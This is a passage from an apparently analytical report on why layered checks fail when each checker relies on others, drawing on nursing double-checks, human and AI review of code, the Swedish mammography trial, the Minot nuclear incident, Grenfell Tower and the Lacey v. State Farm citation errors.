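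The median pair completed one of the seven items. Of the pairs, 48% checked the dose, 30% the drug, 24% the patient's identity, 12% the time and 9% the route. Forty per cent did not notice that the name and date of birth on the patient's wristband differed from those in the record.

These scores partly reflect what the pairs had already done together. During the preparation, 99% had looked up when the patient last received the drug, so repeating this a few minutes later may have seemed pointless. This is the checked-earlier rule applied to work the person has just taken part in. It doesn't justify skipping the check of the patient's identity, because many pairs had not established that the first time.

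Nurses on real wards also complete some parts of a check much more often than others. Koyama and colleagues describe a British study in which observers watched 2,000 doses at a children's hospital. Nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently calculated the dose only 30% of the time. The calculation takes more effort than reading a label, and a second person's answer is especially useful at that step. In Sydney, wrong doses were the most common error among medicines for which a second check was optional.

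#### Why nurses leave checks out

Ten of the 14 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review looked for causes. Nurses checked less when they were busy, when colleagues interrupted them or when no second nurse was free. Crowded medication rooms also hindered checking. On one of the English wards in Sutherland and colleagues' study, a computer on a trolley took up one person's space in the room where nurses prepared medicines, leaving two nurses short of room to work.

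Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap between policy and practice may be a rational adaptation, consistent with the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. They did not test this interpretation. Some of their findings are better explained by Hollnagel's principle than by a simple lack of time, because nurses reported checking selectively. They said they checked more when a drug seemed dangerous, a calculation was difficult or a patient had several illnesses, and less when they knew the drug well.

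#### Attempts to increase checking

The other four studies in the review tested ways of getting nurses to double-check more often.

| Setting | What the hospital introduced | How researchers measured checking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin in two American rehabilitation units | Training, posters and stickers for the second nurse to sign | Signatures on charts | 35% | 72% |
| Infusion pumps in an American children's imaging service | Meetings, reminders, weekly feedback and a check built into the pause before each procedure | Staff reports | 0% | 90% |
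| High-alert drugs in a large Chinese hospital | A standard double-check, barcodes and audits | Inspections and nursing records | Not given | 100% |
| Dose calculations in a Malaysian newborn intensive care unit | Feedback, lectures, posters and a written procedure | Covert observation | 79% | 5% |

The evidence for the three apparent successes came at least partly from staff reports or records, or from inspections. The only researchers who watched nurses covertly found that checking had almost disappeared. They attributed this mainly to a shortage of second nurses and a reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues. Several other steps in giving medicines improved. One failure does not show that the successes were illusory, but the insulin stickers made checks easier to record, so signatures were likely to rise whether or not anyone looked more closely at the insulin.

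The imaging service has better evidence that its checks were real, because second checkers found four programming errors before they affected a patient. More than 90% of cases also started without delay. The service built the second check into its procedure, whereas the Malaysian unit asked nurses to do more without giving them a colleague to do it with.

### A CT report that nobody reads in full

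The two nurses in these studies usually stand side by side, but in the Danish case of the CT report, the people who rely on one another work in three different organisations. Hounsgaard matched the reasons people gave at each step with the ETTO rules that seemed to apply.

| Step | Expected work | Actual work | Reasons people gave | Rules Hounsgaard matched to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital writes the report | The heading lists everything that needs action | The heading gives only the main finding about cancer | This is the agreed procedure | "We always do it in this way here" |
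| General practitioner reads it | Reads the full text | Reads only the heading | The practitioner has always done it this way and it normally works; it saves time for other patients and unexpected situations | "It looks fine"; "it normally works"; "it is normally OK, there is no need to check"; the checked-earlier rule |
| Spine centre assesses the patient | Looks at the scan | Looks at the referral and the patient's age | Same-day target; it is quicker and normally works; the hospital and general practitioner have checked | The checked-earlier and checked-later rules; "doing it this way is much quicker"; "it normally works" |

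Suppose the scan shows no cancer but shows a widened artery that needs treatment. The hospital describes the artery in the text, but the general practitioner reads only the heading, and the spine centre relies on both of them. Each one's approach is reasonable if the others do what it expects.

The hospital's first check succeeds, so instead of examining the scan again, the hospital could put findings that need action in the heading, which the general practitioner already reads. This would work even if everyone kept following the same ETTO rules.

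The table also shows how much of this interpretation is Hounsgaard's own. Only the spine physicians said that they relied on other people's checks. The general practitioner talked about habit and saving time, and Hounsgaard added the checked-earlier rule. The addition is reasonable, since someone who reads only a heading must trust whoever wrote it, but the stated reasons would fit a general shortage of time just as well. Hounsgaard does not report how many incidental findings went unread, so the case shows how a finding could be lost but not how often this happens.

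Another example from the spine centre shows how little people may know about colleagues in their own workplace. Six physicians sorted referrals into two official categories, "urgent" and "normal". In practice they also used "urgent +", "urgent ++" and "urgent +++", and sometimes a physician went to tell the secretary that a case really was urgent. Each physician believed that the other five followed the procedure and needed no extra categories. They had never discussed it. If physicians can be wrong about how colleagues in the same centre label a referral, they can easily be wrong about how a general practitioner elsewhere reads a report.

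### Prescribing in general practice

In *The role of informal dimensions of safety in high-volume organisational routines*, Grant, Checkland and colleagues (2017) describe the handling of test results in British general practice as complex and high-risk. Prescribing is similar, because staff process large numbers of requests and a small detail can matter. In *Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines*, Grant and Guthrie (2017) used Hollnagel's principle to study prescribing. They observed eight British practices and conducted 62 interviews.

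The practices balanced efficiency and thoroughness differently. Some relied more on what staff had learned about patients over many years in the same practice. Others put thoroughness first and let receptionists issue only a limited range of items, or items that a doctor had already authorised. Staff there considered this safer, but it sent more requests to doctors with already full schedules, and the requests took longer to process.

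Thoroughness at one stage can make the next stage less thorough. A doctor with half an hour for 60 requests has 30 seconds for each. If receptionists pass on 120, the doctor has 15 seconds for each, including the ones that need careful thought. A receptionist who has known a patient for ten years may notice an odd request that a hurried doctor would sign, even though the doctor knows more about the drug.

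Grant and Guthrie recommend that health organisations use the principle to examine where they put speed first and which stages are especially risky. This is close to the practical use that Patient Safety Solutions found lacking in 2009. Because Grant and Guthrie studied ordinary work rather than starting from a known mistake, they also avoid some of the problems of explaining accidents in hindsight. But observing eight practices can't establish which balance between speed and thoroughness leads to fewer prescribing errors.

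### Does reliance on colleagues cause the missing checks?

Interviews and a focus group with nurses provide the most direct evidence from hospitals that people decide how much to check partly by judging one another. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses in an Australian focus group were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurse. Nurses interviewed in several Dutch hospitals described deciding to skip the check when the risk seemed low, or when they felt sure of their own and their colleagues' accuracy.

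In Schwappach and colleagues' survey, 15% of nurses agreed that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30% said this of some of their colleagues. Several nurses may have had the same colleague in mind, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that nurses underestimate their own reliance. Nearly all (95%) found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. The checked-later rule rests on this belief, but a person can feel reassured and still prepare the drug carefully. Two-thirds (66%) said that a compulsory double-check made them particularly vigilant, because they took it as a sign that the drug was dangerous.

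Nurses' accounts of their checking can also differ from what they do. In one British survey in Zhao and colleagues' review, 94% of nurses saw no difference in double-checking between weekdays and weekends. Observers in a British children's hospital found significantly more double-checking at weekends, and so did Westbrook and colleagues in Sydney.

Judging by the weekend difference, at least part of the missing checking probably comes from working conditions rather than reliance on colleagues. Nurses presumably don't trust their colleagues less on Saturdays, but they are interrupted less. In the British survey, 85% of nurses named interruptions as an obstacle, 83% named staff shortages and workload, and 65% said that they double-checked less when a second nurse was unavailable. Nurses can hardly be leaving the check to a second nurse when none is free.

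Rank can also weaken a check, even when no one is trying to save effort. Some junior nurses in the review hesitated to ask senior colleagues for a check because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some first nurses raised a concern and would have been better off without a second opinion, because the second nurse wrongly reassured them.

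An observer who counts only the errors that reach patients cannot tell whether the second check catches nothing or the first nurse relies on it and makes more errors. Suppose a nurse working alone would prepare ten wrong doses in 1,000. If the same nurse expects a second check and prepares 15 wrong doses, and the second nurse catches five, ten still reach patients. Ten would also reach patients if the first nurse stayed just as careful and the second caught nothing. To tell these cases apart, the observer would have to record each dose before the second nurse checked it.

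Hospitals that stop double-checking offer another test of reliance, because the first nurse then has nobody to rely on. Schwappach and colleagues describe a hospital where nurses strongly opposed such a change. A year and a half later, they welcomed single-checking and said it made them feel more accountable. A cancer centre in Singapore made double-checking optional after staff came to regard it as a "ritualistic chant". It then recorded four errors a year, compared with six to eight before. One would expect both results if nurses had been relying on the second check. But the Singapore figures come from incident reports, and when one nurse checks instead of two, fewer people can notice an error and report it.

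## Studies of review in which AI writes or checks the work

Most people in the hospital studies and laboratory experiments were responding to another person's check. At the insurance company, a language model writes the first draft, and the company could have a second model check it before any employee reads it. People may rely on a machine differently than on a colleague, since a machine doesn't get tired or take offence at corrections but can't lose its job over a mistake.

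### Checking after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received each board after a robot arm had apparently inspected it and marked the defects in red. The students watched the robot move a camera over trays of boards, but the marks came from a script.

Everyone saw the same 320 images in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. As in Cymek's later mammogram task, the researchers measured effort by how much of each blurred image people uncovered with the mouse and how long they took. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five in the last.

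Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board. They spent about 19 seconds per image in the first block and about 11 by the end, with no significant difference between the groups. But on average, people who followed the robot found 3.30 of the five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.23 of the same five.

People seem to have kept moving the mouse while paying less attention to what it revealed. The researchers had expected them to save effort by searching less. Cymek and colleagues compare this lapse in attention with an earlier study in which people opened the information they needed to catch an automated system's error, but still missed the error and didn't know what the information had been. An employer who logged how long each reviewer kept a document open would not notice this kind of lapse.

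The evidence for the effect is fairly weak. The researchers report p = 0.029, but their test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to about 0.07 in a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. A one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted the direction, but the result depends on only five defects. Their comparisons of area and time also leave out the last block, the only one in which the robot missed anything.

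The misses could be due to the rarity of new defects rather than reliance on the robot, since rare targets are easier to miss. People working alone found defects throughout the session, while those who followed the robot had nothing new to find in the first 240 images. Someone working alone on boards with equally few defects might have done just as badly.

Cymek's non-blinded mammogram experiment comes closest to a replication, although participants believed their partner was a person. Second inspectors did not find significantly fewer of the late targets than people working alone. People may attend less closely after a robot than after a colleague, or the 2023 effect may have been partly chance. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a person or with a robot. Output was the same in all three conditions, but those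 working with the robot reported the least effort.

### Starting from a machine's review

Most of the evidence on AI review comes from software development, because programmers leave detailed records. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits the change as a "pull request". Colleagues can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it before someone merges it into the program.

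Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a review that ChatGPT had written using GPT-4, and a third from a supposedly automatic review that identified every planted problem.

| | No machine review | ChatGPT's review | Review with every planted problem |
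|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review supplied | None supplied | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted problems in the developer's final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that the developers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. If they had searched as thoroughly as they did alone and then added ChatGPT's findings, they would have found roughly 71% of the planted problems, assuming their misses were independent of ChatGPT's (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). They found 50%, not much more than ChatGPT found on its own. Most of the problems they added were minor. One of the serious bugs ChatGPT missed was in a hexadecimal conversion function that used base 8 instead of base 16.

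ChatGPT's review changed where the developers looked but didn't save them time, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off therefore doesn't explain this result well. A reviewer who hadn't seen ChatGPT's review would have avoided the problem.

GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, so the 42% figure is out of date. The complete review is a better guide to how developers work after a strong model has reviewed the code, and they mostly accepted it. But Tufano and colleagues did not test a review that found nearly everything but missed one serious bug, which is the case that matters most to a company with a good AI reviewer.

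### How people review code written by AI

Most of the 239 software practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written code less than code written by people.

An eye-tracking experiment partly supports them. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 practitioners review four short files in which labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. People had written all the code, and each passage was labelled for some participants but not for others. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex passages, and scanned it just as closely. They may have spent some of the extra time reading the label, which included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used this prompt in their review. The researchers planted faults in the files but did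 not measure how many of these the participants found.

The practitioners in that experiment reviewed code for less than an hour. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for changes over seven months among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, systems that can write and submit code with little supervision. They divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

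Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because people who had good reason to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. But the number of comments depends on how many problems the code has as well as how closely reviewers look. If the agents' code improved, even reviewers who read every line would have approved more and commented less. The main agents all received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. However, they found that approvals were more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the code. Workload may also have mattered, since the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

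Many AI-written pull requests receive no visible human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of them in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* and found no recorded review for 61%. AI agents alone had reviewed 59% of the rest, and only 16% of all the pull requests showed any human participation.

In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues found that people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. This does not support the idea that people leave AI's work for other AI systems to review. But about 26% of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with less than 2% on human-written ones. The study could not count people who read the code without commenting, so the true share of human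 review is probably higher in both groups.

Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code gets less attention:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. The human review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for it.
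- *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests that people write with AI close without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members.
- Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code.

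The last figure covers only code that somebody reviewed, so people could be skipping many AI-written changes while discussing the others at length.

Some programmers trust a review less once they know an AI wrote it. One person interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that code authors see such a review and think "no human reviewed it". Another expected people to ignore a review bot because its first versions had raised so many false alarms. Some reviewers therefore keep the AI from posting its own comments, or add a note that they have personally reviewed the code. The note reassures the code's author that a person was involved but, like the signatures at the insurance company, doesn't show what that person checked.

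### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

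| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in code that no human reviewed, because total output also grew. Of every 100 pull requests early in the study, about 11 had no human review. If output grew 3.1-fold over the same period, there would be about 99 such pull requests out of 310 at the end, nine times as many.

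Human reviewers may have begun to rely on the AI's earlier check, but a shortage of time would explain the data equally well, because AI review spread while their workload was doubling. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, and nearly all the growth was in approvals without comments. Reviewers also showed little sign of checking AI-written code less carefully than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments.

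Company policy also caused some of the decline in human review. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. This is an example of Hollnagel's organisational rule of reducing redundancy, and it did not require any individual reviewer to take a shortcut.

#### What reverts can reveal

To see whether more bugs got through, He and colleagues looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week of merging, these developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but the likelihood that they would open a new feature rose by almost the same amount.

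A revert shows that somebody noticed a fault, traced it to a particular change and decided to undo it. If many changes had immediately broken the product, that would probably have shown up in the figures, so the study is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But programmers often fix a fault with another change instead of a revert. They also can't revert a change because of a security weakness nobody has noticed, and they may keep code that works but is hard to maintain.

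Even a large decline in review quality might barely affect the revert rate. Suppose that 1,000 changes contain 50 faults, and that one in ten faults that escape review leads to a revert. If reviewers catch 70% of the faults, 15 escape and lead to one or two reverts. If reviewers catch only 35%, 32 or 33 escape and lead to about three reverts. More than twice as many faults escape, but the revert rate rises only from about 0.15% to 0.33% of changes, and programmers also revert changes for other reasons.

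Rapid growth also keeps the revert rate down, because reverts of older changes are counted against a much larger number of new ones. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

In the study, pull requests with the AI label were six or seven percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, meaning that a smaller share of them undid earlier changes. The figure doesn't measure how often people undo AI-written code.

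Another, more encouraging explanation for the flat revert rate is that the AI reviewers were finding the bugs people no longer looked for.

### How much do several AI reviewers add?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half the bugs before the change was merged, and people had found the other half afterwards. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, included 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second among its top five findings, or 71.9% overall. A model released five months earlier found 47.7%.

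Together, the human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 found 82.1% of the bugs. If the AI's misses had been independent of the humans', the total would have been 86%. The bugs that people missed were therefore also harder for the AI, as Littlewood and colleagues' argument about errors of varying difficulty predicts. Still, people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and AI models were better at finding severe bugs. The models did much worse on two large private codebases, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the project.

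The 82.1% figure depends on people looking as carefully with an AI reviewer as they did without one, and Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that they would. If the people had found only a random half of the bugs they did find, the combined total would have been about 77%. That is more than the AI found alone, so even a less careful human reviewer would have been useful.

Adding more AI reviewers helped much less. Yang and colleagues had another agent merge the findings from several separate reviews into one list. The figures in brackets show what the reviewers would have found together if their misses had been independent and the merging agent had kept every correct finding.

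| AI reviewers | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people found later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one review | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three reviews | 68.0% (96%) | 53.6% (87%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, five reviews | 70.4% (99%) | 53.6% (97%) |
| Three different models | 66.8% (96%) | 52.8% (86%) |

Shared misses probably don't explain the whole shortfall, because the merging agent could also discard correct findings. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the three different models, found 70.0% of the first group on its own, more than the merged review did. Still, a company paying over three times as much for three reviews would have gained only a few percentage points.

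#### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second comparison, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

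Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a measure that accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Buying the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less variety than it appears to.

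An AI reviewer that makes the same mistake as the AI author will approve it. For an author A and a reviewer B answering the same question,

When A is wrong, the probability that B gives the same wrong answer is the probability that B is also wrong times the probability that their answers match when both are wrong.

The 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong. If model B is wrong on half of the questions that model A gets wrong, B will agree with 30% of A's mistakes and disagree with the other 70%. A second model can therefore be a useful check even when the two share many errors. It is less useful for estimating how accurate the first model is. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

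More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

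But reviewers don't have to vote, because a single objection can be enough to stop a document. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. Someone must still work out which objection is correct, though, and investigating the others takes time.

The insurance company would face a simpler problem first. Three different models given only the draft could not detect that its figure of 4 million euros for the supplier's debt is wrong. All three might detect the error if the company also gave them the accounts, which show a debt of 40 million.

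### Do AI agents leave checks to one another?

Some current models have an effort setting, a built-in trade-off of the kind Hollnagel described for machines. When Yang and colleagues raised it from low to maximum for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, the share of bugs found rose from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. The standard prompt encouraged models to report only important findings. When GPT-5.6 Sol was instead asked for a more comprehensive list, its detection rate rose by about five percentage points at similar cost.

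AI reviewers also sometimes accept an author's claims without checking them. In one task involving Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both stated what it was supposed to do. In another, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as an example of correct code and concentrated on other parts of the file. Across six leading models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file containing the bug, but only 56.2% identified it. Like the students who followed the robot, the models could look in the right place and still miss the fault. Running the code accounted for only 8% of their steps. These failures resemble the ETTO rule "it looks fine" more than either rule about other people's checks, because the models trusted the author, not another reviewer.

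Yang and colleagues also gave a second agent an existing review to improve. This raised detection from 65.6% to 67.1% for the bugs people had caught before merging and from 49.0% to 52.0% for those they found later, at about twice the cost. In a smaller test, *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), AI models wrote solutions to 12 programming issues, reviewed solutions from other companies' models and decided what to change. Four of the 40 completed attempts passed hidden tests before the review, and only the same four passed afterwards. With only 12 issues and no human reviewers for comparison, the test gives little idea of how useful such reviews are in general.

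These results don't show that one agent relied on another, because shared blind spots would also make a second review unproductive. To test for reliance, researchers could give an agent the same code several times and change only whether the agent believes another agent has checked the code or will check it later. This should be easier than the equivalent experiment with people. Yang and colleagues already recorded how many steps each agent took and how often it ran the code, so they could measure any drop in effort directly.

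### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can improve layered review comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening among about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms.

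Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings. Each woman's scan is usually read twice, so this cut leaves about 1.1 readings per woman, meaning only around one in ten had a second human reader.

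Detecting more cancers at screening does not always help, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test of whether radiologists missed something dangerous. There were 12% fewer of these in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives no sign that removing most of the second readings did harm, but it leaves some doubt about how much the women benefited.

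The AI let the hospitals use second readers where they were most likely to matter, and it evidently identified low-risk mammograms well enough. The radiologist who read a low-scoring mammogram also knew that no colleague would read it afterwards, so the checked-later rule did not apply.

The trial did not establish how closely the radiologists looked. They may well have spent less effort on mammograms with low scores, which would be the checked-earlier rule applied to a machine. If so, the AI was reliable enough that the screening programme still did better. The researchers could tell because cancers that screening missed were diagnosed later. The insurance company has no such follow-up for its supplier reports, and may learn of the missing 36 million euros of debt only when the supplier stops paying.

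## Inquiries into failures where each checker relied on another

If the supplier stopped paying, an investigator would ask the author, the manager and the compliance reviewer why none of them had opened the accounts. Investigators have asked similar questions after several real failures. Some people answered that they thought a colleague had checked or would check. Others had not known that the check was their job, which leaves the same gap in the review even though nobody relied on a colleague.

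The people involved in these failures were working with real colleagues, unlike most of the laboratory volunteers. Investigators can sometimes establish what each person involved believed about the others.

### Nuclear missiles at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force had meant to send only missiles without warheads. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defence, examined the causes in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

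The bomber was to carry two pylons, one under each wing, with six missiles on each. The mistake began when maintenance staff at Minot replaced one of the scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for daily work, which still listed the original two pylons, including one whose warheads had not been removed.

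Four groups should have noticed. The "breakout" crew, which opens the storage building, had to check every weapon inside before any other work began. The convoy crew had to check the missiles before towing them away, the crew chief before accepting them at the aircraft, and the aircrew before accepting the load. The breakout crew did not check properly, and the other three groups did not follow their procedures.

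In Swain and Guttmann's handbook, a person who checks someone else's work with a written checklist misses 10% of the errors. Four independent checks of that quality would together miss one error in 10,000. But the checks at Minot were not fully independent, because the crews were all moving missiles that the work documents listed for the flight, and a missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without.

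The checks had also become easier to skip. The first check should take about 45 minutes, and to save time convoy crews had started work before it was finished. That day, people were connecting the trailer to the tow vehicle while the breakout crew was still checking. Staff had once marked missiles without warheads with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by then staff at Minot used only a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. Crews had also once recorded serial numbers and signed for the weapons at every handover. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for intercontinental missile warheads, which regularly leave the base.

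The evidence that this was a chain of people using the checked-earlier rule is indirect. The Board thought the crews might have skipped their checks because they believed that no nuclear weapons were involved. They could have got this belief from the crew before them, the paperwork or the look of the missiles. Relying on the look of the missiles is closer to another of Hollnagel's rules, "it looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y". In its account of the incident, the Board does not report anyone saying that they had relied on another crew.

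Some people may not have known what the check required. The Board interviewed other breakout, convoy, loading and flight crews and found that some did not think the instruction to "verify" the payload called for a physical check. Someone who took it to mean consulting the paperwork could have done that carefully and still sent the warheads to Louisiana.

The convoy crew at Barksdale had more reason than anyone to assume that the missiles were safe, since four groups at Minot should already have checked them. They followed the procedure anyway and found the warheads. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, nobody had noticed for 36 hours that the weapons were missing. The crew's example shows that someone at the end of a long sequence can still check properly, though it doesn't establish why practice differed between the two bases.

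Air Force inspectors, a further layer of checking, had not noticed that the crews' routines had changed. Their readiness inspections required only a limited demonstration, sometimes with a single aircraft. An inspector who sees a crew perform the full procedure learns little about what the crew does on an ordinary day.

### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread through combustible cladding that builders had added during a refurbishment. In its final report in 2024, a public inquiry concluded that everyone who helped choose the materials for the external wall thought someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe (quoted in The Construction Index's *Grenfell conclusions*).

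Three firms were central to the refurbishment, and their reasons for not checking differed:

- Studio E, the architect, maintained that its job was to guide the building's appearance and that other parties were responsible for fire safety and compliance, according to Dezeen.
- Rydon, the main contractor, relied "entirely" on its cladding subcontractor to point out errors in the design, according to Inside Housing's *What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry report said about the key players*. Construction Management's *Grenfell Inquiry* adds that Rydon relied inappropriately on building control, the officials who check that building work meets the regulations.
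- Harley Facades, the cladding subcontractor, did not know the properties of the materials, although it was the specialist. The inquiry found that it too had assumed that someone else was responsible for fire safety.

Rydon's position resembles that of the manager at the insurance company, who also had a specialist and an official check to rely on. Much as in Hollnagel's two rules, Rydon could assume that Harley would have noticed any problem with the design and that building control would catch whatever Harley had missed.

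Studio E's defence is different, because saying that fire safety was never its job does not imply that anybody examined the cladding. Diffusion of responsibility describes this better than either rule. Studio E also made the argument to an inquiry that was deciding how much to blame it, so it had good reason to say that the job belonged to someone else, whatever its staff believed at the time.

A lack of expertise may have done as much damage as reliance on others. Studio E had never overclad a high-rise building, and Rydon's team was inexperienced and knew too little about the building regulations. If either firm had accepted the job of checking the cladding, it might still have approved it. Rydon relied on Harley as a specialist without investigating whether it was competent, and on a fire safety strategy that it didn't realise was unfinished. It also decided against retaining the fire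 engineering consultants Exova.

In Hollnagel's trauma case, each doctor left the patient's dislocated hip to the others. This case is simpler, because doctors who treat accident victims presumably know how to examine a hip. According to Patient Safety Solutions, Hollnagel uses it to argue that reviewers should begin with what normally happens, then ask which trade-offs people made and why those trade-offs failed this time. Here, reviewers would ask who normally examines the rest of the body when several doctors gather around a head injury. If somebody just usually gets round to it, the hospital was also depending on luck in the cases that went well.

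### Invented citations in *Lacey v. State Farm*

An American lawsuit over an insurance claim is the clearest record of both rules at work in one sequence. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the policyholder, Jacquelyn Lacey. In April 2025, they filed a ten-page brief arguing that the insurer, State Farm, should not withhold certain documents. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases did not exist, and several quotations were invented.

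The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge appointed by the court as special master to settle disputes over evidence. He ordered the lawyers to explain under oath how the errors got into it and who was responsible. Their declarations are attached to his order, which the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025) placed on its public record.

| April 2025 | Who | What they did | What they assumed about other checks |
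|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Trent Copeland, the senior lawyer, at Ellis George | Sent K&L Gates an outline that he had prepared partly with AI tools, without mentioning them | The people drafting the brief would check the citations |
| 9–13 | An associate at K&L Gates | Drafted the brief, and verified the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline | The outline was "already cite checked" |
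| 12–13 | A partner at K&L Gates | Made general comments, without going through the citations | The outline was accurate, and the final preparation would include a citation check |
| 13–14 | Copeland and his firm | Took responsibility for the final version and filed it | Someone had done a thorough citation check |

The associate used the checked-earlier rule, and the partner and Copeland each used both rules. Copeland's firm came first and last in the sequence. When he sent the outline, he expected the drafters to check it, and when his firm filed the brief, he assumed that a check had taken place. Nobody at either firm appears to have checked the outline's citations, and nobody asked whether anyone had, whereas in the fuel-tank incident from Hollnagel's book the earlier check had happened.

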